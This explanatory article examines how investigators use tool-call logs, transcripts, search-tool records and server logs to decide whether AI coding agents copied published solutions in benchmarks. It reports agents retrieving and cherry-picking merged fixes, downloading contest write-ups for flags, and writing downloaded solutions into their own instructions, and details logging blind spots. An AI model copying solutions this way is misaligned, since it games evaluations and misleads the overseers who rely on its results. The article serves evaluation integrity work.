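# Tool-call logs and retrieval records as evidence that an AI agent copied a solution

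## What must be shown to say that an agent copied

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a web search, a browser or a command line. People often give agents tasks that somebody else has already solved in public, such as fixing a bug in a popular software library or solving a puzzle from an old security contest. An agent that can search can find the earlier solution and submit it. The software that runs the agent usually keeps some record of what the agent fetched, and investigators check that record when they suspect copying. How much the record proves depends on what it captured and on what else could explain the answer.

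Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a clear case from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had to fix a bug that the maintainers of an open-source project had already fixed. The project's files came in a git repository, which stores the history of the code as a series of saved changes called commits. The repository still contained commits from after the date of the bug, including the fix. The agent found the fixing commit and printed its diff, the list of lines that the commit removes and adds. It then ran `git cherry-pick`, a command that applies an existing commit to the current files, and this put the published fix into its answer.

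Nobody would argue about that run, but only because the harness, the software around the model, saved the commands. A language model only produces text. The harness picks the tool calls out of that text, runs them, and decides how much of the output goes back to the model. The model's context window is what it can read at a given step: the task, its own earlier steps, and whatever tool output the harness has passed along. A tool-call log is the stored list of the calls, with their arguments, results and times. In Composer's case, one entry would hold the command that printed the commit and at most 400 lines of output, because the agent had set that limit in the command.

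A transcript is the full saved record of a run: prompts, visible reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "trace" or "trajectory", and notes that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. The difference between the two matters here because a page can reach the harness without reaching the model.

### Four explanations of a match

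Without the record of Composer's commands, we would know only that its patch matches the maintainers' patch. That match could have come about in four ways.

The agent may have retrieved the fix, which is common in some settings. Jain's team had an auditing model read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that asks agents to repair real bugs from public projects. According to the auditing model, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web in 57% of the runs and reproduced it nearly word for word. In another 9%, it extracted the fix from the git history.

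An agent may have written the fix from training memory, without retrieving anything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of models from three companies reproducing published fixes when prompted.

Someone may have given the agent the fix. The user can paste it into the prompt, another agent can pass it along, or the bug report may already contain it. The Terminal-Bench team found developers doing this on the public leaderboard for its benchmark of command-line tasks. One had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. Another had uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of the agent's setup, which the developer said was an accident. In a third product, ForgeCode, the agent both retrieved the solution and received it as instructions. It starts by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded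 the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The later steps of those runs, read alone, would show an agent following its instructions.

The agent may also have worked out the same fix on its own, because some bugs have few other fixes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that annotators rated 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (a 500-task set from the SWE-bench family) as trivial changes, and that these fixes average five changed lines. OpenAI prints an even smaller fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two search patterns in the web framework Django so that a username can no longer end in a line break. The bug report itself suggests `\Z`, so an agent that had never seen the published fix would have trouble writing a different one.

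### The chain from source to answer

To conclude that an agent copied from a source, an investigator must show four things: availability, access, exposure and use. *Availability* means that the solution was somewhere the agent could reach. *Access* means that the agent, or a tool acting for it, obtained the source containing the solution. *Exposure* means that the solution's text entered the model's context window. *Use* means that the text affected what the agent wrote. A log can strongly suggest copying even when any one of the four is missing.

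Availability fails when the agent searches a place that does not hold the solution. Cursor built a stricter harness in which the repository starts as a single fresh commit, so an agent that searches the history with the same commands Composer used finds no later fix to copy. Showing that no solution was within reach anywhere is much harder. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the other branches had been removed from one benchmark's repositories but the tags had not. Tags are named pointers into the history and may still lead to the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a model that copied a working implementation from a leftover build folder without using the history at all.

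Adams and colleagues, who run evaluations at the AI company Poolside, give an example of failed access. An agent working on a Django bug tried to download the repository's recent history from GitHub and search it for commits that mention the feature in question. The solution was public and the agent was clearly looking for it, but the command ended with exit code 128, git's code for a fatal error, so the log entry proves only an attempt. An agent can also find information related to the solution without seeing the solution itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for agents that had looked at future commits. It found that Claude Opus 4 had searched a repository's history for a string of digits and come across a later commit that changed the tests for the bug it was fixing. That information is useful, and looking it up was arguably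 improper, but CAISI found no run in which the model viewed the actual fix.

An agent can retrieve a solution without the model seeing it. In one run that Jain describes, the agent asked GitHub for the list of files changed by a merged fix to the database Apache Druid. GitHub's response includes the diff of every file, but the agent's command kept only lines containing the word "filename", so the model should have received just a list of files. Knowing which files to edit helps considerably on a large project, but the list doesn't show what to change in them. Jain writes that the agent went on to reproduce the fix, which this command alone cannot explain. The agent may have fetched the diff in another call, or the model may have remembered the change or worked it out once it knew where to look.

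An agent that reads a solution has not copied it unless it also uses it. Suppose an agent writes a patch, runs the tests, opens the published fix to compare, and submits its own patch unaltered. The solution was available, the agent obtained it, and the model read it, but the agent did not copy it.

In real cases, the same text can often reach an agent from more than one source. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs simulated bank transfers from agents' logs and treats every earlier record that contains the right account number as a candidate source. It does not identify which record influenced the model internally, because its method does not test for that.

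Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace agents' work, why it is hard to show that an agent used a document it opened. The harness itself logs that the agent opened the document, but the log can't establish whether the answer depended on it, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the document. The order of events does not settle the question, and neither does a citation or a line of visible reasoning, which Wang and colleagues class as the agent's own declaration, the weakest basis for linking a document to an answer. To test dependence, an investigator has to intervene, for instance with a sealed rerun, which repeats the task without access to the source.

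Composer's cherry-pick is an exception. Git copied the fix into the answer, so it would have been there even if the model had never read it, and the command itself is evidence of use.

### Comparing outputs and observing the route

Without a log, an investigator has to rely on similarity between the agent's patch and the published fix. SWE-bench (2025), the team that maintains the original benchmark, measured this with a script that strips comments from both patches, ignores files the published fix did not touch, and checks whether every block of the published fix appears word for word in the agent's patch. Across submissions to SWE-bench Verified, excluding one outlier, the average exact-match rate was 6.7%, or about 34 of 500 tasks, and the highest was 13%.

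The standard way to weigh one such match is to divide the chance of a match if the agent copied by the chance of a match if it did not. If none of those 34 matches came from copying, then agents that copy nothing still match about one time in fifteen, and a match can multiply the odds of copying by at most fifteen (1 divided by 0.067), even if copying always produces a perfect match. For a short fix, the true factor must be a good deal lower, because the 6.7% is an average over all tasks, including long fixes and failed attempts. If some of the 34 were copies, agents that don't copy match less often and a match is stronger evidence, but we can't determine how many were copies by comparing patches.

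High similarity can also wrongly suggest copying. The outlier had a match rate of 78.7%, but the SWE-bench team found that its file held 2,236 answers instead of 500. Of the 500 that belonged there, 16 matched, which is ordinary. The extra answers were probably published fixes that somebody had included by mistake.

A match is stronger evidence of copying when the only correct answer is an arbitrary one than when there are a few good answers. In Cybench, a benchmark of old security contests, the agent must recover a secret string called a flag. CAISI's transcripts show many models guessing at flags, and none ever guessed right, so the chance of a lucky match is close to zero. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a contestant's write-up, filtered it for the prefix that flags carry, got a flag back, and submitted it in its next turn. Together, the match and the log seem to leave no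 doubt that GPT-5 copied the flag.

Similarity between two solutions does not show how the second came to resemble the first. A log can show this, but only through the kinds of activity it was set up to record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant with an unusually careful log, acknowledges that the log does not capture what happens inside the commands the agent runs. A script may fetch or copy anything, and the only way to detect this is to compare the working folder before and after. A recorded retrieval is therefore strong evidence of access, but an empty log is weak evidence of anything until one knows what it would have recorded. Logs are most useful for showing access and exposure, while similarity is evidence of use when the shared details are unusual enough.

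### Copying, ability and permission

People arguing about a copied solution are often arguing about whether the agent could have solved the task without it, which is a separate question. In Cursor's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of those successes, or about 55 points of the score. When Jain's team removed the git history and restricted the internet, the score fell by 14 points to 73.0%. These totals suggest that the agent could have solved most of the tasks on which it copied, although it may have recalled some fixes from training, which the stricter harness does not prevent. A copied answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent could not have written its own, and the lower score is little help in identifying which answers were copied.

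Whether copying was forbidden is a separate question, and a tool-call log can't answer it without the instructions the agent received. Terminal-Bench now scores any run that found its solution on the internet as zero, and it removes a submission if the developer gave the agent task-specific information. Other tests are designed for the agent to use everything around it, and Jain allows that broad access may be a legitimate part of those. CAISI had left the internet open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software packages, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read the corrected code. Hamin and Edelman, introducing CAISI's findings, define evaluation cheating as solving a task in a way that spoils the measurement. By that definition an agent can cheat without breaking any rule it was told about, which is one reason they advise evaluators to put clear rules in the prompt.

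Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the task prompt that ruled out online solutions and copying from other parts of the git history. In early tests, this reduced the behaviour but did not end it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) likewise cites findings that prompts reduce the behaviour when they name the forbidden channels, and that switching off the network does not eliminate it. Adams and colleagues also point out that a vague task can no longer excuse an agent that copies after reading the rule. Even so, they would not call one case outright cheating. An agent working on a task about reconstructing a graphics program searched for similar problems, as a human engineer would have done, and found a small published program that had inspired the task but was not the same as it.

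## What the logs record, and who keeps them

A single download by an agent can leave a record in five places: the transcript, the harness's log, the search provider's systems, a network proxy, and the server of the site the agent visited. Different people hold these records, and an investigator can rarely get all of them.

### Five places to look

The transcript usually belongs to whoever ran the agent. It is the best evidence of exposure, because it contains the tool results as the harness gave them to the model. Some evaluators publish their transcripts. According to CAISI, the SWE-bench repository holds logs and trajectories for leaderboard submissions. After the discovery that agents could look up fixes in the git history, outsiders checked those files to see how much this had affected the results. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified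 without internet access, a setting it had not found clearly specified in the benchmark's documentation.

The developer or company that operates the agent holds the harness's log, which in a simple harness may be the same file as the transcript. The log is good evidence of access, but whether it also contains the returned text depends on how the developer set it up.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer search tools that run on their own servers. The developer's harness doesn't fetch the web pages itself when an agent uses these tools, so its log can contain only what the provider sends back. The provider may have a fuller record, but an investigator would need the provider's cooperation to see it.

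A network proxy is a machine that relays an agent's internet traffic, and whoever runs the agent's network keeps the proxy's log. The proxy records downloads that a script makes inside a shell command, which a tool-call log can miss. But most websites encrypt their traffic, so unless the proxy can decrypt it, the log shows only the domain, the time and the amount of data. An entry for github.com could come from downloading a published fix or a harmless software package.

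Evaluators can also block sites at the network level. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, and in its cybersecurity tests it allows package installation and a list of approved domains. Such a block is good evidence that the agent could not get the solution over the network, unless it had a search tool running on a provider's servers, because those searches bypass the block. A filter in the search tool's own settings is weaker evidence. The tester rhyannonjoy reports in *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* that OpenAI's domain filter did not work when tested.

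The owner of the visited site has a server log, which typically shows the requester's IP address, the time, the path, the status code and the number of bytes sent. This log can confirm access without relying on the suspected agent's developer. But an entry is often hard to link to a particular agent. A provider's search tool makes requests from the provider's addresses. If the tool uses a stored copy of the page, the site receives no request.

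### An invented log, entry by entry

A query or URL is of little use unless the investigator can tell which run it belongs to. A good log entry has a run identifier, a step number that points to a place in the transcript, and, if another agent started the run, that agent's name. When CAISI used AI models to review its transcripts, it had them return message numbers so a person could go straight to the suspicious step.

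Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in tabkit, an invented library for reading spreadsheets. The library drops the last column of a row when that column is empty. The published fix is in `fix-815.patch`. All the entries below have the same run identifier.

| Time | Agent and step | Call | Logged result | What the entry proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | main, 3 | Search for "tabkit last empty column missing" | OK; five titles and URLs, including `fix-815.patch` | The agent searched for the bug and received the address of the fix |
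| 10:02:40 | main, 4 | Fetch `fix-815.patch` | HTTP 200; `url_not_accessible` | The agent tried to get the fix and failed |
| 10:03:05 | main, 5 | Start agent s1 with the task "read fix-815.patch and explain it" | OK | The main agent asked another agent to read the fix |
| 10:03:31 | s1 (parent: main), 1 | Fetch `fix-815.patch` | OK; 2,140 characters, text saved | s1 obtained the fix |
| 10:03:58 | s1 (parent: main), 2 | Report to main | "It keeps the last field if the line ends in a comma." | The main agent received a description of the fix |
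| 10:06:20 | main, 9 | Run `curl -s` on the fix's URL, saving to `p.diff` | Exit code 0; no output | The server sent some reply, and the command showed none of it to the model |
| 10:06:44 | main, 10 | Run `cat p.diff` | Exit code 0; 2,140 characters, text saved | The main agent's harness had the fix and returned it as tool output |
| 10:07:30 | main, 11 | Edit `parser.py` | OK; 14 new lines | The agent wrote these lines 46 seconds after printing the fix |

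Anthropic's fetch tool reports its errors inside a response with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. A log that kept only the code would make a failed fetch look like a successful download.

The `curl` command has a similar problem, because by default it finishes with exit code 0 even when the server replies that the page doesn't exist. `p.diff` would then contain an error page. The site's server log could show whether that happened, but here the agent printed the file, so we can compare the saved text with the fix. We can also be fairly confident that the main agent's model read that text, unless the harness shortened the output before passing it on.

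If the log had no field for the parent agent, s1's fetch might look like part of an unrelated task. The main agent's entries before 10:06 show only a search, a failed fetch and the start of s1. Only s1's entries show that the main agent had also received a one-sentence description of the fix by then. That description helps a lot with a bug this small, but it contains no code to copy.

The log doesn't prove that the agent used the fix. It may have settled on the same 14 lines before printing the file. To find out, we would have to check what it had written by then and how closely its lines match the fix.

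### What the providers' search tools return

If the search runs on a provider's servers, the developer gets much less information than the log above contains. The table compares five tools, based on OpenAI's and Google's developer guides for web search, Anthropic's *Web search tool* and *Web fetch tool*, and Google's *URL context*.

| Tool | Search queries | Pages listed | Text of the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
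| OpenAI web search | Usually | Cited pages by default; all consulted pages on request | No field described for it |
| Anthropic web search | Yes | All search results by default | Encrypted, plus up to 150 readable characters per citation |
| Anthropic web fetch | Does not search | The page it fetched | Yes |
| Google Search grounding | Yes | Cited pages | No field described for it |
| Google URL context | Does not search | Every page it tried, with a status | No field described for it |

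OpenAI's tool reports three kinds of action: searching, opening a page, and searching for text within a page. The last two are available only with reasoning models. To get the full list of pages, the developer has to request the `sources` field. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface doesn't offer that list.

Anthropic's search tool returns the URL and title of each result but encrypts the page's text. The developer can store the encrypted text and send it back to continue the conversation, and Anthropic's servers then decrypt it for the model. An investigator could in principle resume a saved conversation this way and ask the model to quote the page. The quotation would be the model's report of the text, so the investigator would still have to check it against the public page.

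In newer versions of the tool, the model writes code that filters the search results before they reach its context window. A result on the list is then evidence that the model had access to it, but not necessarily that the model saw it. If the developer sets `response_inclusion` to "excluded", the API leaves out the search calls and the results that the code has finished processing. A developer who chose this setting to save space could have no record of the search in the response.

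Anthropic's fetch tool is much better for an investigator. It returns the page's text and a retrieval time, although the tool may have used a stored copy of the page. It accepts only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the output of one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. An investigator with a complete transcript can therefore find where the agent got the URL.

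Google's search tool returns the queries, a block of search suggestions for display, and the citations. Its URL context tool reports whether each retrieval succeeded, but rhyannonjoy notes that the page text goes into the model's context window and is not returned in the response. The response does include a count of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In Google's example, the user's prompt is 27 tokens and the retrieved material is 10,309, so we can tell that the model received a lot of text, but not what it was. A request can cover up to 20 URLs, so the total is hard to divide between pages.

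### Why a citation list is not a browsing history

A citation links a passage in the answer to a page, so citations leave out any page the agent read but didn't cite. OpenAI says its inline citations show only "the most relevant references" and that the full list of sources is often longer. With Anthropic's fetch tool, citations are off unless the developer turns them on, so an agent can fetch many pages and cite none.

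Copied code is especially likely to go uncited because all three companies attach citations only to the text of the model's reply, and an agent usually writes a bug fix through an editing tool or a shell command. The agent might copy a patch word for word, reply "I've fixed the bug", and leave the citation list empty.

A citation doesn't prove that the agent relied on the page, and asking the model what it read is no substitute for the list of sources. In rhyannonjoy's tests, the model often overcounted its sources.

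### OpenTelemetry leaves out the text by default

Developers who want a standard log format can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation's start time, end time and attributes. A span can also include the identifier of the span that contains it, so s1's fetch would appear under s1, and s1 under the main agent.

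The project's conventions for generative AI specify what to record about model calls, tool calls and agents. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the recent additions, including details of tool calls in version 1.38 and a span for retrievals in version 1.40. These additions do not necessarily mean that a trace contains whatever the agent retrieved.

By default, logs that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions do not record what a tool returned. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classes the attribute for the model's input, `gen_ai.input.messages`, as "Opt-In", so the developer has to switch it on. This attribute holds the chat history, including tool arguments and results. In OpenTelemetry's example, a weather tool receives "Paris" and returns "rainy, 57°F". A web page or document returned by a tool would go in the same place, so it would be recorded there only if the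 developer had switched the attribute on. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, explains that prompts and responses are off by default because they often contain personal data.

If text logging were switched off, our invented log would contain only tool names, times and token counts, though the token counts would still be of some use. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for a 10-kilobyte page, so the tabkit fix would be roughly 500. If the model's input grew by that much after `cat p.diff`, not counting what the model itself had written, it could have received the fix or any other file of the same length.

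Version differences can hide records as well. Greptime notes that version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing logging software should not change versions by default, so logs from the same month may use different names. The messages may also be in a separate event rather than in the span. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and that, as of August 21, they were in development with no official release. An investigator should check which version a log follows before concluding that something is missing from it.

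### What happened, what mattered and what supports the answer

Even with all logging enabled, a log records only events. In a survey of 71 works, Wang and colleagues distinguish between recording that a step happened, showing that it influenced the outcome, and showing that its content supports a claim. A log entry for an opened file records a step, but showing that the file influenced the outcome usually takes an experiment. To check that the file supports a claim, we compare their contents, regardless of whether the agent opened it.

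Support and copying are different relations, though they're easy to confuse. The tabkit manual might explain why the agent's patch is correct even if the agent never looked at the manual. The agent might also copy a mistake from the published fix that nothing supports. Of the nine relations that Wang and colleagues define, "derive" is the closest to copying. It means that someone or something produced the new content by transforming the old content.

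They also ask how each link in a record came about. The harness can emit it, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. In the tabkit case, the harness emits the entry for `cat p.diff`, an auditor might infer that the 14 lines came from the patch, and the agent might declare the same thing in a comment. These three kinds of link deserve different amounts of trust, even if they all appear in one file.

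Whether a log is accurate is separate from whether it is protected against later changes. Somebody can edit an entry that the harness recorded correctly, and a well-protected log can preserve a false statement by the agent. Without signing or other protection against tampering, we have to trust whoever holds the log not to have changed it. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they compared did not report any such protection, though the systems may still have it, and some of the descriptions are preprints.

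### How long the records last

The search-tool guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give a retention period in days, so anyone who needs a provider's copy should ask for it early and check what terms the customer agreed to. It is safer for the developer to save each full response during the run, with the source list switched on where the provider offers one.

Some customers have zero-data-retention terms, under which the provider agrees not to keep their prompts and outputs after returning the response. Anthropic's basic search and fetch tools are eligible for these terms. Filtering with code is not eligible because it relies on Anthropic's code-execution service, but developers can turn the filtering off to become eligible.

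These terms remove the provider's copy of the query and the page, but not the responses the developer has saved, including any encrypted search results. They also don't bind the websites, and Anthropic warns that publishers may keep any parameters in the URLs Claude fetches from their sites. If the developer has deleted its files, the site's server log may be the only remaining record of the retrieval.

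## When the page fetched is not the text the model read

An investigator can misjudge what the model read even when the log records a download correctly. Before a page reaches the model's context window, it may pass through a cache, a length limit, a filter or another model, and any of these can change the text or remove the solution. The model can also read a solution without opening its page if the text appears in a search result, another agent's report or an old note.

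If the page fetched differs from the text the model read, an investigator can wrongly accuse the model of reading a solution it never saw. The investigator can also miss a case where the model did read the solution, or the part of it that mattered.

| What happens to the text | What the log shows | What the model saw | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search result includes an excerpt | A search and no opened page | A few lines, perhaps with the answer | Missed case |
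| The tool uses a stored copy | The page's URL | The page as it was on an earlier date | Either |
| The tool cuts a long page | A successful fetch | The start of the page | False accusation |
| A second model summarises the page | A successful fetch | The summary | Either |
| Code filters the page | The page or its URL | Whatever the code printed | False accusation |
| A sub-agent reads the page | A short report, in the parent's log | The report | Missed case |
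| The harness compacts the conversation | The full text or only a summary of it | The full text at first, the summary later | Either |
| The harness loads notes from an earlier session | No retrieval in this session | The notes | Missed case |

### Search results and stored copies

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave models search results with a title, a URL and the first 40 words of an article, following the format of widely used search tools for agents. A short bug fix, such as the `\Z` fix for Django, would fit in 40 words, so an agent could read all of it without opening a page.

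Some search tools give the model text from pages it never opens. The basic version of Anthropic's web search loads every search result into the model's context window. The developer's copy of that text is encrypted, so an investigator can't tell from the log which part of the solution's page the model received. OpenAI's tool has a low, medium or high setting for how much search text the model gets. OpenAI says the setting doesn't fix an exact number of tokens, so it is only a rough guide to how much the model read. With either tool, an investigator who counts only opened pages will miss some exposure. It is safer to assume the model may have read every search result, and then look for evidence of how much text came with each one.

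The text may also come from an old copy of the page. By default, Amazon Bedrock answers both searches and page requests from AWS's own snapshot of the web. OpenAI's search tool uses the live web by default, but developers can switch it to a `cached` mode that uses only saved content. Anthropic's fetch tool may also use a stored copy. Developers using newer versions can prevent this by setting `use_cache` to false, according to *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide.

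Suppose an author posts a puzzle on Monday and adds the solution to the same page on Friday. An agent fetches the page on Saturday but receives a copy saved on Wednesday. The log shows the right URL and Saturday's time, and an investigator who opens the page finds the solution there. Accusing the agent would be a mistake, because the model read only the puzzle. If the author later deletes the solution, an agent might still receive an old copy that contains it, while the investigator sees a page without it.

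Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a version problem of this kind that a software developer ran into. Claude was looking up a new type of table in the messaging app Slack. It linked to the correct documentation page but reported outdated limits, most likely because it had read a stored copy. Someone who saw only the link would have had reason to think Claude had read the current page.

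An investigator can check the saved text from Anthropic's fetch tool. Each result from Anthropic's search tool includes the date the site was last updated, which is the best clue to which version the model received. If that date is earlier than the solution's publication, the model probably received a version without the solution. On Bedrock, even a logged request for a page is weak evidence that the model read it, because AWS says that if the page isn't in its cache, the model may tell the user so or answer from the best information it has.

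### Cut, summarised and filtered pages

Most fetch tools limit how much of a long page they pass to the model. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, cuts text at 50,000 characters by default and leaves a visible marker at the cut, which an investigator can search for in the transcript. Anthropic lets developers set their own limit in tokens. Based on Anthropic's estimate of page sizes, a 5,000-token limit would keep roughly the first fifth of a 100-kilobyte page, so a solution posted in the comments at the bottom would not reach the model.

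A token limit can cut a page off before its main content begins. In rhyannonjoy's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a fetch with a 5,000-token limit ended partway through a link in the navigation menu, so the model didn't receive the tutorial below it. Another page used JavaScript to load its code examples. Anthropic's tool doesn't run JavaScript, so the model received the page's title, a notice and a placeholder. An investigator who opened that page in an ordinary browser would see the examples and might assume that the model had seen them too. These results rely on Claude's account of what it received, but they agree with what Anthropic says about the token limit and JavaScript.

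Shell commands have the same problem. Anthropic says that when a successful command's output is too long in Claude Code, its coding agent, the model gets only a preview and the path of a file that holds the rest. A command that prints a long solution is therefore good evidence that the model read the first part of it. To show that the model read the rest, the investigator needs a later step in which the agent opened that file.

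Claude Code's WebFetch tool, unlike the similarly named web fetch tool that Anthropic offers to developers, usually doesn't give the model the page's own text. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the web-scraping company Zyte, WebFetch converts the page to Markdown, a plain-text format, and runs a prompt on it using "a small, fast model". For most fetches, Claude receives the small model's output. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) identified the small model as Haiku 3.5 and found that the tool cut pages to 100 kilobytes before that model read them. Strands also has a second model process the page by default.

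In these cases the small model read the page and the main model read the small model's answer. How much of the solution reached the main model depends largely on the prompt given to the small model. "Which functions does this page mention?" might return a few names, while "give me the complete patch" might return all the code. An investigator should read both the prompt and the answer before concluding what the main model saw, because the URL is evidence only that the page was accessed. A word-for-word comparison of the agent's patch with the page can also miss copying, since the small model may have reworded the solution.

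Code can also filter a fetched page before the model reads it. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, this filtering is on by default in the company's newer search and fetch tools. The response contains the filtering program's output. The investigator should compare the solution with that output, because the rest of the page never reached the model.

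Each search record has a `caller` field that identifies the program that ran the search. If the developer chose to omit those records, the output might contain part of the solution with nothing to show which page it came from. The investigator would then have evidence of exposure but would have to find the source another way.

### A sub-agent that passes on one idea

An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of a task. In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally works in a separate context window. Anthropic says the parent agent sees only the sub-agent's final result, not its intermediate tool calls or outputs. This can almost completely hide where an idea came from.

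Suppose an agent has to solve Warm Spell, an invented programming puzzle. The input is a list of a million daily temperatures, and the program must find the longest run of days whose temperatures average above 20 degrees. A blog post gives a solution in 70 lines of Python, with an explanation.

The agent first writes a program that checks every run of days, which is far too slow. It then starts a sub-agent to find out how people solve the puzzle. The sub-agent opens the blog post, reads the whole solution, and reports one sentence: "Subtract 20 from every temperature and find the longest run with a positive total."

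That sentence supplies the hard part of the solution. For the temperatures 18, 23, 19, 22 and 14, subtracting 20 from each gives −2, 3, −1, 2 and −6. The first four numbers add up to 2, so those four days average above 20. All five add up to −4, so the answer is four days. Programmers already know fast ways to find the longest run with a positive total, so the parent can write the rest itself. It produces 30 lines in another programming language, with its own variable names.

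An investigator searches the parent's log for the code in the blog post and finds none of it. The two programs don't look alike either. If the investigator stops there, they will miss the case, because the parent got its central idea from the post.

The sub-agent's log supplies most of the missing evidence. It shows that the sub-agent opened the post before writing the sentence, and we can check that the sentence describes the post's method. This is good evidence that the parent got the idea from the post, but only the sub-agent's model read the published code. An investigator who merged the two logs into one file would be less likely to miss the case, but could easily make a false accusation that the parent's model had read the code.

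If nobody kept the sub-agent's log, the sentence has no known source. The sub-agent might have remembered the trick from its training data or worked it out. Wang and colleagues list tracing information between agents as an open problem in their field. They use "candidate link" for a path along which content may have reached an answer when no record establishes that the content supports the answer. The path from the blog post to the parent's program is at least a candidate link. Even a complete log would leave some doubt about whether the parent needed the report, because subtracting the threshold is a common trick that the parent might have thought of without help.

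Claude Code can also start a sub-agent as a fork, which inherits the parent's whole conversation. If the parent has read a solution, the fork can copy it without fetching anything. An investigator who looked only at the fork's own tool calls would find no retrieval.

### Summaries and notes from earlier work

During a long run, the conversation may outgrow the context window. Some harnesses then compact it by replacing the earlier messages with a summary. Suppose an agent prints a published fix at step 12, the harness compacts the conversation at step 60, and the agent writes its patch at step 80. The log correctly shows that the model read the fix, but by step 80 the model could read only what the summary kept of it.

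If the summary contains one sentence about the fix and the patch repeats 40 lines of it exactly, the summary can't account for the match. The agent may have opened the fix again, saved it to a file, or remembered it from training. A summary that contains the code would easily explain the match, so an investigator needs the summary as well as the original messages. Some harnesses might save only the compacted conversation, and then the fix could be missing from the record.

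Notes can carry a solution from one session to the next. An agent might read a fix on Monday and write down how it works, and the harness might load that note on Tuesday when the agent starts a similar task. Tuesday's log would contain no search or fetch. Hagar describes several sources of such notes, including saved information about the user, files the agent opens when it needs them, and instruction files in a code repository. Opening a file leaves a tool call in the log. If the harness inserts the note, the log may not show it unless the developer recorded the model's full input.

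In Claude Code, when the model uses a command such as `cat` to view a file in a subfolder, say `parser.py`, the harness also loads any `CLAUDE.md` in that subfolder, which developers use for standing instructions. The log entry might name only `parser.py`, even though the model also received the contents of `CLAUDE.md`.

A short note about the user can change which sources a model lists first in its answer. Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, in 3,000 trials. For each question, the models got the same ten search results, and in most trials they also got a one-sentence note about the user. Notes that named a publisher the user liked to read made that publisher more likely to appear among the first three sources, by 33 to 39 percentage points on average. When the publisher was right-leaning, the share of GPT-6 Luna's answers with it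 in the first three rose from 8% to 58%. A note about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

The experiment shows that two runs with the same question and search results can produce different answers because of a single sentence. Hagar's harness put that sentence in a hidden message just before the question, where a user would not have seen it. A clean search history is therefore weak evidence that an agent worked without help, unless there is also a record of the notes it started with. The experiment was about citations, so it doesn't measure how often agents copy solutions from notes.

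### Saving the model's exact input

The best remedy is to save exactly what the harness sends to the model before every call. Hagar's auditing framework, TRACE, does this on Pi, an open-source harness. It saves the complete context, the request sent to the model's provider, and every tool call. It also records which notes the harness selected, how the harness inserted them, and what changed in the agent's working folder. The agent cannot access the logging program.

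In the Warm Spell example, such a record would contain the sub-agent's sentence and show the first call in which the parent's model could read it. It would also show that the code from the blog post never entered the parent's context. Hagar switched compaction off for the election experiment, but a harness that saved the context before every call would also capture any summary that compaction produced.

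The developer should also keep each page as the server sent it, before any tool cuts or filters it. Comparing the page with the saved context shows what the tools removed. Hagar kept the text of all 50 articles in the experiment and published it with the search results. A developer who can't keep whole pages can keep a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the page's contents. Changing even one character of the page changes the hash.

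A full copy of the fetched page is much better evidence than a hash. A hash takes up almost no space and avoids storing other people's text, but it can't be turned back into the page, so it is useful only if the investigator can find an identical copy elsewhere. Many pages contain a date or an advertisement that changes with every visit, which changes the hash even if the solution stays the same.

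Saving the whole context for every request takes a lot of space because each request repeats the conversation so far. If a run has 100 model calls and the context grows by 2,000 tokens each time, the last request contains 200,000 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes by Anthropic's estimate. All 100 requests together contain 10.1 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes, fifty times as much. The harness can avoid most of this by storing each message once and keeping a list of which messages went into each request. The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The saved context may include passwords, customers' data or private notes, and whoever keeps it has to protect it for as long as a dispute might arise.

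Saving requests doesn't work as well with search tools that run on a provider's servers. The harness sends its request before the search runs, so the saved request can't contain the results. With Anthropic's search tool, the next request does contain them, but they are encrypted. A developer who wants a complete record has to run the search and fetch tools too. Hagar did this by giving the models fixed search results and local copies of the pages, with no internet connection.

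That is practical for a planned test, but it changes the system under study. Hagar says that TRACE is not meant to reproduce any particular commercial product, and an agent may behave differently in a product with its own tools and instructions. Once a run has finished in such a product, the investigator can no longer save the context and has to work with whatever text the product kept.

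## Tracing a passage in the answer to a retrieved record

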